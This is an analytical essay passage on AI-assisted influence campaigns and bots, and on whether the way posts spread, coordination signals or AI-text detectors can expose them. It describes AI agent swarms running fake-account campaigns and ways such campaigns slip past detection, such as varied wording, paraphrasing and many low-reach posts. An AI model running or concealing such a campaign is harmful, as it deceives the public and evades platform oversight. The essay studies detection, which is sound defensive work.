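*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) studied about 3.6 million tweets on the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence. Its classifier labelled nearly one in three users as bots. These accounts produced 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies, so counting replies would have overstated human argument more than counting posts would have overstated human activity.

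The bots mostly promoted what people had written and directed much of their activity at well-connected users. Humans were on average 1.8 times as central in the network as the bots, by a measure similar to the one Google first used to rank web pages. In the group that supported independence, only bots associated hashtags about independence with words about fighting and shame. Stella and colleagues conclude that bots increased people's exposure to inflammatory material, though they measured interactions rather than what people saw.

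Bots and humans were active at similar times of day, and both became much more active on the day of the vote. An investigator who looked only at the time of day posts appeared would have had trouble telling them apart.

The share of bots is uncertain. On test data, the classifier recognised 99% of bots but also mistook about 12% of humans for bots. If it made the same errors in Catalonia, a true share of about 24% would have produced the reported one in three.

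### How central the bots were

Later work made bots look less important to the spread of political content. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, returned to the Catalan referendum and also studied France's 2018 Yellow Vest protests. They separated unverified bots from accounts that behaved like bots but had Twitter's verification badge. Most of these verified accounts belonged to news organisations, journalists or public figures.

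Verified accounts made up less than 1% of the total but got the most retweets per account. Unverified bots, about 40% of accounts, retweeted others more than expected but were only slightly more central than humans. News outlets that did unusually well on Twitter compared with their web audience had more bots retweeting them, but also more humans. The association with bots disappeared when the analysis used their share of all retweeters instead of their number.

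This is a good reason to doubt that bots dominated those discussions, but an account doesn't need to be central to affect how a platform ranks a post. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think* (2021), González-Bailón said that further studies would have to test whether bots were more successful at manipulating the ranking of content.

Other studies disagree about how common bots are and whether they write differently from people. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), on a referendum in Chile, found few bots under strict criteria. Their content was similar to that of regular accounts, but their network behaviour was different, with some bots forming well-connected communities. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (2023) found that a small number of bots posted a disproportionate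 share of tweets, generally in less toxic language than humans used. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), which studied conspiracy theories on X, found that bots used hashtags and mentions more than twice as often as the most prolific human spreaders.

Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, examined 92,078 users at the core of the Black Lives Matter discussion on Twitter in June 2020. They classified between 42% and 55% as bots, depending on the minimum probability of automation they required. The difference is about 12,000 accounts, though Li and colleagues consider the range narrow. An investigator who removed every suspected bot before measuring a cascade could get quite different results from two reasonable thresholds.

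They also found that groups of activists with more exposure to bots lost more of their connections to one another after the protests peaked. The study is observational, so something else about those groups may explain the loss. But if bots did cause it, a campaign could damage a movement even if the campaign's posts didn't spread widely.

### What exposed AI-assisted campaigns achieved

The bot studies mostly describe automated accounts in general. The most detailed comparison of known campaigns that used AI is *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), from Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine cases and concluded that AI had helped campaigns produce more material, faster, but that the material's quality remained low. Judging by public engagement figures, the campaigns reached few genuine users.

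| Campaign | What it produced | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review (probably Chinese) | Short posts and comments written with ChatGPT, in three languages | No traction beyond artificial amplification |
| Operation Undercut (aligned with Russia) | AI-generated cartoons and altered videos | Engagement mainly from its own accounts and others that amplified it |
| Operation Overload (pro-Russian) | Videos impersonating officials, journalists and celebrities | Little attention outside its own network |
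| CopyCop (linked to Russia) | More than 200 websites set up in 2025 | Minimal engagement with its posts |
| Shadow Play (pro-Chinese) | More than 4,500 YouTube videos by 2023 | 120 million views but few genuine comments |

In June 2025, OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, an operation that used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments on them for Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and X. The number of comments can be a poor measure of interest when an operation writes them itself. When Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked for similar accounts on X, they found some promoting China and others attacking it, and they suspect that a commercial operator with several clients runs them.

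Shadow Play fits Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's conclusion least well. Its videos averaged roughly 27,000 views each, if the view and video totals cover the same videos. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy point out that some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But most people who watch a video never comment on it, so a lack of comments doesn't show that nobody was watching. If the views were genuine, the channels had a large audience that hardly reacted, and a detector based on comments would have missed the campaign.

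Investigators also disagree about CopyCop. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report minimal engagement, while VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the operation was already very visible. Both can be right if many people saw its stories through other accounts or news coverage rather than its own posts.

DiResta (2026) rates AI's contribution more highly in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review published in October. DiResta concludes that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The review reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. Planning like the Iranians' would leave no direct trace in how posts spread.

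Most of the campaigns in Graphika's review would have been hard to find by searching for posts that spread unusually far, because their posts hardly spread among genuine users. The campaigns' own accounts supplied much of the activity. That could be useful evidence of coordination, but it is a different pattern from the one premise B describes.

### Whether exposed campaigns are typical

Investigators can only report on campaigns they have found, and clumsy ones are easier to find. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say the campaigns' infrastructure made signs of inauthenticity easy for researchers to spot. Their examples include visible watermarks, poor grammar, and instructions to a language model left in published articles.

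For example, suppose investigators expose 40 of 80 clumsy campaigns but only one of 20 skilled ones. Skilled campaigns would make up 20% of all campaigns but only about 2% of those exposed.

AI companies' reports have a different bias. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel the company has identified. This selection probably makes the average operation look more sophisticated than it is. Disruption may also reduce measured reach, because blocking an operation early keeps it from building an audience.

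An AI company can also observe only the use of its own models. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report from September 2026, describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel that relied on freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with little human involvement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would see such a campaign in its own records. The report draws partly on unnamed American officials and calls the campaigns crude.

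Engagement figures also leave out people who encounter a story elsewhere. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that researchers at Clemson University followed false stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. Jackson and Hendrix say such operations now try to change what people talk about more than what they believe, so searches may be a better measure of success than likes.

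Chatbots can also spread a story. Shortly before the November 2026 US elections, a video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. The video's view count would not include people who heard the claims only from a chatbot.

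The low engagement in Graphika's cases is therefore good evidence about those campaigns but much weaker evidence about undetected ones. It would be just as wrong to assume that undetected campaigns are successful, since some may have escaped notice because they reached almost no one.

### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that the next campaigns may be much harder to recognise. They describe swarms of AI agents that work together, adapt to the people around them and imitate human groups. They argue that language models can produce more propaganda without making it less credible, and can cheaply write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. They add that the eventual impact of swarms is not predetermined. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated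 Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, extended the concern to democracy and development in Africa.

The warning is a forecast, and the campaigns exposed so far support only part of it. Frenkel and colleagues describe agents that could already run a campaign with little supervision, but did so crudely. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign.

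The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview suggests that AI-run accounts can fit into a community. But those accounts did not have to keep up a conversation among themselves or make it look spontaneous.

A swarm that could do so would undermine most of the corrections for planted activity. In the thread with 40 planted comments, each comment could come from a different persona, with some agreeing with the post and others attacking it, at intervals typical of that subreddit. Counting distinct commenters would not expose them, and the votes might split as they do in a real quarrel. The thread would resemble many other fast, crowded and controversial threads that have no controlled accounts.

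Premise E is therefore doubtful, for reasons that depend on the campaign's skill. The exposed campaigns were often recognisable, but mostly from their errors and artificial amplification, and their posts spread little among genuine users. A capable swarm might produce the fast, contentious threads that the argument predicts, but it would largely control that pattern and could change it once investigators began to look for it.

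## Whether spread can reveal an AI-run campaign

Premise F is that the way posts spread distinguishes campaigns from genuine disputes. Even if campaign posts spread faster than genuine ones, the difference would have to be large to be useful, because genuine posts vastly outnumber campaign posts.

### Four detection targets

An investigator who sets out to detect an AI-run campaign might end up detecting any of four things:

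| Target | What the investigator has to show | Example with no political campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Controversy | Readers are split over a post | An argument about a computer giveaway |
| AI authorship | A language model wrote the text | A job seeker's AI-assisted post on LinkedIn |
| Coordination | Several accounts are acting together | Fans who agree to post the same hashtag at noon |
| Hidden sponsorship | Someone is concealing who is behind the posts | A company's disguised advertisement |

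Every influence campaign hides who is behind it, but it doesn't have to involve controversy, AI or coordination. For example, one paid writer with a single account could spend months praising a government in a friendly forum. An AI-run campaign also uses AI to write its content, and is usually coordinated.

A tool that detects one target well therefore won't necessarily detect another. Even a perfect version of Hessel and Lee's early predictor of controversy would flag the argument about the giveaway, and a perfect detector of AI text would flag the job seeker.

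Posts themselves may reveal little about who sponsors them. In a case from August 2026, OpenAI blocked the ChatGPT accounts behind a pro-Russian operation that had invented an Israeli research institute. Ginzburg (2026) reports in *OpenAI חשפה*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that the institute's website published articles copied from other sources and claimed links to well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. An AI-text detector might well have correctly classified the copied articles as human writing. Unlike outside investigators, OpenAI could examine how the operation's accounts had used ChatGPT.

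Tracing a post to the first account that published it doesn't reveal the sponsor either. *Social diffusion sources can escape detection* distinguishes finding the account that started a cascade from finding the person or organisation behind that account. It also notes that an account may be able to hide its role from the public but not from a platform's administrators, who have logs of everything it did.

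### How often a spread alarm would be right

Suppose a platform examines one million posts, of which 1,000 come from campaigns. Its alarm fires when a post spreads unusually fast or far. The alarm fires on 40% of campaign posts and 20% of other posts.

| | Campaign posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 199,800 |
| No alarm | 600 | 799,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The alarm flags 200,200 posts, and only 400 of them, or 0.2%, come from campaigns. If reviewers spent one minute on each post, they would need more than 3,300 hours to find those 400 and would still miss the other 600 campaign posts.

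The same result follows from a general rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in a campaign post than in another post. For this alarm, it is 40% ÷ 20% = 2. Before the alarm, the odds that a random post comes from a campaign are 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%. The alarm doubles the odds to 2 to 999, which is still only a probability of about 0.2%.

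For half the alarms to be correct, the number of false alarms would have to fall from 199,800 to 400. The false alarm rate would then be 0.04%, 500 times lower than the assumed 20%.

The figures of 40% and 20% are made up, and the real rate could be lower for campaign posts than for other posts. Most of the exposed campaigns that Graphika reviewed hardly spread among genuine users. If the alarm flagged only 10% of campaign posts and still flagged 20% of other posts, its likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and unusual spread would be weak evidence against a campaign.

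### Comparing campaigns with genuine disputes

The 999,000 other posts in this example include recipes and holiday photographs, but premise F is about genuine disputes. Suppose that 50,000 of the other posts are part of sincere political arguments, that the alarm fires on 60% of those 50,000, and that all the campaign posts are about the same subjects as those arguments.

| | All posts | Posts about political disputes |
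|---|---|---|
| From campaigns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| From other users | 999,000 | 50,000 |
| Alarms on campaign posts | 400 | 400 |
| Alarms on other posts | 199,800 | 30,000 |
| Probability of a campaign before the alarm | 0.10% | 1.96% |
| Probability of a campaign after the alarm | 0.20% | 1.32% |

The alarm raises the probability of a campaign among all posts but lowers it among posts about political disputes. An investigator looking only at political disputes would do better to examine the posts that did not set off the alarm, where the probability of a campaign is 2.9%.

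The alarm could still be useful if genuine disputes set it off less often. But a study that compared campaign posts with all other posts could not establish whether it is useful, because the study might only show that political posts spread differently from posts on other topics, such as recipes.

### Classifying posts by diffusion alone

The most careful attempt to classify posts purely by how they spread, *A Kernel of Truth* (Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes, 2020), studied true and false rumours rather than campaigns. It used the retweet cascades that Vosoughi and colleagues had collected, but removed the text, times and user identities. This left only the shape of each retweet tree and some rough facts about the accounts in it. The main tests used cascades with at least 600 participants.

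They first tried familiar measures such as size, depth and breadth. They then tried a method called a graph kernel, which describes a tree by the small pieces that make it up:

1. They labelled each participant in one of two ways. One label recorded how many people had retweeted directly from that participant, and the other recorded how many accounts the participant followed. Both used broad ranges instead of exact numbers.
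2. A program combined each participant's label with the labels of the neighbouring participants in the tree, so that the new label described a small piece of the tree.
3. It repeated this step to describe larger pieces.
4. It counted how often each piece occurred, and a classifier learned which counts went with true rumours and which with false ones.

| Information available to the classifier | F1 score |
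|---|---|
| None (best possible guessing) | 0.16 |
| One measure, such as size, depth or retweets in the first day | About 0.16 |
| 32 measures together, including structural virality | Little or no better |
| Pieces of the tree, labelled by direct retweets | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Pieces of the tree, labelled by accounts followed | 0.68 to 0.77 |

The measures that a simple alarm based on spread would use were therefore almost useless, even though Vosoughi and colleagues had found clear average differences between true and false rumours on several of them. Two groups can differ on average but overlap too much for the difference to help classify a single case.

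The score of 0.77 mostly reflects who took part. A version of the model that ignored how participants were connected scored 0.68. It grouped them by how many accounts they followed and used only the size of each group. Adding the shape of the tree raised the score by 0.09.

When Juul and Ugander matched true and false cascades by size, nearly all the differences in shape and speed disappeared, which makes the simple measures look even less promising. Rosenfeld and colleagues set a minimum size but did not match cascades by size, so their graph kernel hasn't been tested this way. Size alone probably doesn't explain the kernel's success, though, because a classifier that used only size did no better than guessing.

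The trees themselves are also somewhat uncertain, because Vosoughi and colleagues inferred who had retweeted from whom, using a method called time-inferred diffusion. DeVerna and colleagues compared this method with others they considered plausible. In one comparison, two methods applied to the same cascades differed by 22 percentage points in the proportion they placed below a certain level of structural virality. A classifier that relies on small pieces of the tree could learn features that the reconstruction created.

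Even a score of 0.77 would be much less useful for finding campaigns, because campaigns are rarer than the cascades the model was trying to find. The guessing score of 0.16 implies that those made up about 9% of all cascades. If 77% of the model's warnings were right and it found 77% of the cases, it would be about 34 times as likely to flag a cascade of the kind it was looking for as any other cascade. If a campaign detector had the same ratio and only 0.1% of posts came from campaigns, a flagged post would have about a 3% chance of coming from one.

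Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that their approach should be hard to manipulate, because a dishonest author would have to influence the behaviour of many honest users. But a campaign with enough accounts might not need honest users, since it could build part of the cascade itself. The data can't be used to test how well the classifier would work in that case, because Vosoughi and colleagues had removed tweets that appeared to come from bots. Rosenfeld and colleagues also say they had no suitable data for testing resistance to manipulation.

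Some related results sound better than they are. In *An Information Diffusion Approach to Rumor Propagation and Identification on Twitter*, Osho, Waters and Amariucai (2020) report about 90% accuracy in predicting how true and false topics diffuse, not in identifying false rumours. Their models also used information about the messages and the people who posted them. According to *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, other classifiers separate rumours from posts that are not rumours, which is also a different task from identifying false rumours.

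Premise F therefore has no direct support. Testing it would require a large set of confirmed campaign posts and a set of genuine disputes from the same platform and weeks, on the same subjects, with cascades matched by size. Such data are hard to get. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues blame platforms' strict data-sharing rules for a lack of benchmark campaigns, so they assemble artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones.

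### Adding evidence of coordination

Weak evidence can still be useful when combined with strong evidence. Suppose some sign of coordination appears in 50% of campaign posts and 0.1% of other posts, making it 500 times more likely in a campaign post. In the same million posts, it would appear in 500 campaign posts and 999 others, so about 33% of the posts with the sign would come from campaigns.

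If the spread alarm is independent of the coordination evidence, it flags 40% of those 500 campaign posts and 20% of the 999 others. That leaves 200 campaign posts and about 200 others, so a post with both signals has about a 50% chance of being part of a campaign. In the odds formula, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 1,000, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into roughly even odds.

Independence here has a precise meaning. Among campaign posts, those with signs of coordination must set off the alarm as often as those without, and the same must be true among other posts. Otherwise, the relevant alarm rates are those among posts that already show signs of coordination:

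| Alarm rate among coordinated-looking campaign posts | Alarm rate among coordinated-looking other posts | Probability of a campaign after both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 25% |

In the second row, the alarm adds no evidence. This could happen if any group of accounts that posts together, whether a campaign or a fan club, makes a thread grow quickly. The speed would then result from the coordination, and an investigator who multiplied the two ratios would count the same activity twice.

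In the third row, the alarm lowers the probability from 33% to 25%. Breaking news might have this effect, because thousands of people post the same link within minutes of an earthquake, which looks like coordination, and their posts also spread very quickly. Coordinated-looking posts that spread slowly would then be more suspicious than those that spread fast.

Requiring both signals also misses more campaign posts when the signals are independent. Checking for coordination alone finds 500 of the 1,000 campaign posts, while requiring both signals finds only 200.

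The results depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. The next table keeps the same likelihood ratios and assumes the signals are independent.

| Campaign posts per million | Probability with coordination evidence | Probability with the spread alarm as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 91% |

### How strong coordination evidence is

The best argument for relying on coordination is that organisers can't easily avoid it. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns from several continents that posed as grassroots movements. It looked for groups of accounts that produced messages together, rather than judging each account separately, and found very similar patterns in all the campaigns.

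The paper attributes this to incentives. Unlike genuine activists, who care about their cause, hired participants have little reason to invent distinctive personalities or vary their posts across accounts. Organisers usually lack the resources to make them do better.

Language models weaken this explanation because they make it easy to vary the wording of messages. But the accounts still have to promote the same message, so they will probably still show some coordination in subject, target or timing. Investigators may have to look for similar meaning instead of similar wording. That is likely to produce more false alarms, because people who agree with each other also say similar things.

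A likelihood ratio of 500 may therefore be too high for any single sign of coordination. On a Russian campaign's websites, for example, articles that shared most of their sentences with another article were about four times as common as in the regular French press. A likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability of a campaign from 0.1% to only 0.4%.

### Recognising AI text in short posts

People can barely recognise AI-written political posts. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) reports on a November 2026 PNAS study in which 1,122 people tried to tell real posts about the 2024 American presidential debate from AI-generated ones. They identified the AI-generated posts in 58.6% of comparisons, a little better than guessing. They did better with posts from TikTok and worse with posts from X.

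The participants also tended to attribute negative posts to people and positive ones to AI, so a campaign's hostile AI-generated posts might arouse less suspicion than its friendly ones.

Suppose a reader correctly identifies 58.6% of AI-written posts and 58.6% of human-written ones, judging each post on its own. The reader's verdict of "AI" would have a likelihood ratio of 58.6 ÷ 41.4, or about 1.4, which is weaker than the assumed spread alarm. The verdict would also be evidence only of AI authorship, and many people use AI for ordinary posts.

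Software has more trouble detecting AI-written text in short posts than in articles, because there is less text to analyze. Suppose each sentence by a language model provided independent evidence of AI authorship, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A two-sentence reply would give a combined ratio of 1.5² = 2.25, while a 14-sentence article would give 1.5¹⁴, or about 290. Sentences by the same author are not independent, so the true gap would be smaller, but longer texts still provide more evidence.

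A single accuracy figure for all detectors would be misleading. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propaganda Forensics* that classifiers trained on AI text can be very accurate on familiar material but transfer poorly to other models, subjects and languages. Paraphrasing or human editing can make AI-written text even harder to recognise.

### Combining many uncertain judgements

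One way round the problem of short posts is to judge many of them together. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in November in the journal PLOS ONE, took this approach:

1. Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages and inserted them into streams of real ones.
2. Several detectors scored each message for signs of AI authorship. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model than GPT, performed best.
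3. Grimme combined the scores by user, period and topic, looking for places where AI-written messages were concentrated.
4. After the method had recovered the artificial campaigns, Grimme applied it to posts about the 2024 American presidential election.

A simple calculation shows why combining scores can help. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written posts and 5% of human-written ones, and an account has published 20 posts. If AI wrote all of them, the detector has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least ten. If a person wrote them all and the detector's errors are independent, the chance is about one in 90 million.

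But the errors are probably not independent. If something about a person's style causes the detector to flag one post, it will probably flag many of their other posts too. Combining the scores would then make repeated mistakes look like certainty. The method can also be right about who wrote the posts and still flag an honest user who has AI polish everything.

Grimme found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in the election data. The result is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because Grimme knew which messages in the experiment were artificial, whereas nobody has a complete list of the campaigns active during the election. More AI-written posts could also mean that more ordinary voters had started using AI.

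### Leaked instructions and repeated text

Mistakes sometimes reveal a campaign. Icard and colleagues studied 2,646 French-language articles from 84 websites belonging to CopyCop, the network in which Graphika found minimal engagement. They compared these with 2,385 human-written articles from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. Both collections covered December 2024 to December 2025.

They had a language model search the CopyCop articles for traces of the instructions that the campaign had given its own model. It found three kinds:

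| Kind of trace | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article did not mention President Macron |
| A false identity | 81 | A claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience |
| Stray English | 42 | An English invitation to subscribe by email |

The most revealing trace was a ten-point checklist that one website published by accident. Its instructions included rewriting an article in French, removing references to other media, condemning Macron and Ukraine's president, and writing positively about Putin. A leak like this is evidence of both AI authorship and the campaign's purpose. The stray English invitation to subscribe is much weaker evidence, because it could also come from a website template.

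Traces appeared on 50 of the 84 websites (60%) but in only 238 articles (9%), so an investigator was much more likely to find one by examining a whole website than by reading a single article. Icard and colleagues warn that the absence of a leak doesn't show that a person wrote an article. They call their counts approximate because they did not check the language model's judgements against human ones.

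Repeated text was another sign. In nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles, more than half of the sentences also appeared in another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the regular press articles. CopyCop's articles were also vaguer and more negative than those in the regular press. Quoted sentences made up 11% of their text, compared with 32% in the regular press.

Icard and colleagues tried to identify the model that wrote the CopyCop articles by asking seven models to rewrite both those and the press articles. They assumed that a model changes AI-written text less than human-written text. All three models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which earlier investigators had suspected, changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles. But so did two related models that nobody had suspected, and one of them showed the largest difference. The test supports the suspicion about Llama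 3 but doesn't prove it. It took an average of 95.5 hours on a graphics processor for each model, so it is impractical for screening millions of posts.

Icard and colleagues started from lists of websites that the French agency VIGINUM and the threat-research team Insikt Group had already exposed, so none of these methods discovered the campaign. The study shows what investigators can learn about a known campaign, but it doesn't measure how many innocent websites the same tests would flag. Its only comparison group is professional journalism, which differs from CopyCop in much more than authorship.

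### Signs of coordination on Telegram and Reddit

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, tried to combine several signs of coordination into one score. They analysed 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine subreddits, covering subjects such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. For each channel or subreddit, they measured:

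- H, the average similarity in meaning between its messages
- B, how much its messages came in bursts
- R, how many of its most common three-word phrases also appeared in other channels
- D, the variety of its vocabulary

Burstiness is the closest of these to a measure of speed, although it describes when a source posts, not how a cascade grows. If μ is the average gap between messages and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, then:

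B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Perfectly regular posting scores −1, random timing scores about 0, and extreme bursts score close to 1.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and gave all four the same weight:

score = 0.25 × (H + B + R − D)

Variety of vocabulary counts against coordination because they expected AI-assisted or templated messages to repeat the same words.

Some ordinary communities looked suspicious on a single measure. Messages in r/CredibleDefense, a forum for military analysis, were more alike in meaning than those in any Telegram channel in the two main collections, because its members use the same specialist terms. The subreddits r/news and r/PoliticalDiscussion had burstiness scores from about 0.55 to 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.73 for IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel and the burstiest on Telegram. Breaking news explains the bursts on Reddit, so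 a burst of activity is poor evidence of a campaign.

The combined score worked better in some respects, ranking IntelSlava first in four of the six collections. But it also ranked Rybar, another well-known pro-Russian channel, last among the Telegram channels in all six. Rybar publishes in Russian, which increased its measured vocabulary variety and left it with almost no phrases in common with the English-language channels. For posts about American diplomacy over Ukraine, the highest-scoring channel translates reports from the front line and is not pro-Russian.

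No one has a reliable list of which of these sources were coordinated, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis could not calculate how often their score was right. They also say the score cannot prove that a language model wrote anything. IntelSlava and Rybar are well known for supporting Russia, so a high score for either would not have revealed anything hidden.

The six Telegram channels also illustrate why coordination and speed are unlikely to be independent. They included both pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian channels, yet all six posted about the Ukraine war in the same six-hour period 21.5% of the time, with peaks around missile strikes and diplomatic announcements. Channels with opposing aims could look synchronised because they were covering the same events.

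### What spread is useful for

The case for using spread is much stronger if its purpose is to decide which posts to examine first. In the example with independent signals, the coordination evidence flagged 1,499 posts. About 400 of them also set off the spread alarm, and each of these has a 50% chance of coming from a campaign, compared with 27% for each of the rest. Reviewers who started with those 400 would find campaign posts almost twice as quickly as they would among the rest, and they would lose nothing if they then reviewed the rest too.

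Assenmacher, Clever and colleagues, in *A Two-Phase Framework for Detecting Manipulation Campaigns in Social Media*, similarly divide the work into two stages. A program first groups incoming messages and picks out suspicious trends, without needing labelled examples of campaigns. Slower analysis then separates normal trends from manipulation. They demonstrated the method on posts from the final days before Britain left the European Union. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because nobody acts on them until the second is complete.

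Spread also helps investigators estimate how much harm a post could do. Suppose one post has a 5% chance of coming from a campaign and a million people have seen it, while another has a 50% chance and only 500 people have seen it. Multiplying the probability by the audience gives 50,000 for the first post and 250 for the second. The first post probably didn't come from a campaign, but it deserves attention sooner. This argument doesn't depend on premise F, because it holds even if spread provides no evidence about who wrote a post.

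A post that nobody sees can't do much direct harm, and reviewers have limited time. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* argues for checking messages for artificial promotion at the moment they become widely popular. It also acknowledges that most information campaigns are benign, so popularity can be a reason to review a post more closely but not to remove it.

Platforms are in a much better position than outsiders to detect an AI-run campaign from how its posts spread. They know how many people saw each post and when each vote arrived, and they can compare this with private information such as which accounts share a device. An outside researcher with only the public counts has much weaker evidence.

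### Late warnings and quiet campaigns

A detector that relies on spread can't flag a post until the post has started to spread. Rosenfeld and colleagues' best model needed a day's data to reach 89% of its final performance, and in the rumour data, 57% of all tweets in the cascades had appeared within a day of the original post. Earlier warnings were possible but less accurate. With one hour of data, when 17% of the tweets had appeared, the graph kernel still did better than the simple measures did with complete cascades.

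Waiting for large cascades also means ignoring most posts. Only 4% of the rumour cascades contained 25 or more tweets, and the main tests used a minimum of 600. The graph kernel did worse when Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered that minimum to 200, probably because smaller cascades contain too little information. Such a method would miss campaign posts that attract only a few dozen shares.

Organisers could avoid notice by spreading a campaign across many posts. If 1,000 posts were each seen by 200 people, the campaign would get 200,000 views without any single post standing out. It could also target small groups, such as one local forum, where 200 views might cover most of the people it wanted to influence. An investigator would have a better chance of finding such a campaign by comparing accounts than by watching for popular posts.

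### Real dissent mistaken for manipulation

False alarms do more damage when they flag political speech. In the example with 50,000 posts from sincere arguments, the alarm flagged 30,000 of them, 75 times the number of campaign posts it caught. If a platform automatically reduced the visibility of every flagged post, it would mostly silence people with something contentious to say. Protest movements would be especially vulnerable, because they try to spread messages quickly and often ask supporters to post at the same time.

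Even experts can find it difficult to separate campaigns from grassroots conversations. *Early detection of promoted campaigns* describes this as a theoretical as well as a practical problem, since it isn't obvious what should count as a campaign. Activists may receive professional help and still believe what they post.

Unusual activity can also mislead the public. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three of the Russian technology company Yandex's data centres. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts in communities supporting Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of these posts received 6.3 million views in total.

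Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the claims mainly to a chart showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from the program Yandex uses to index web pages for its search engine, and the chart did not measure social media accounts.

Graphika then checked the accounts' activity. On the Sunday after the strikes began, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, compared with 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. This 4% fall was a small change for communities whose Sunday totals had risen or fallen by as much as 38% during the previous 11 weeks. The figures don't prove that all those accounts belonged to genuine supporters, but they show that the accounts had not gone quiet. Their supposed silence was the only evidence given in the posts claiming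 that Russia was running them.
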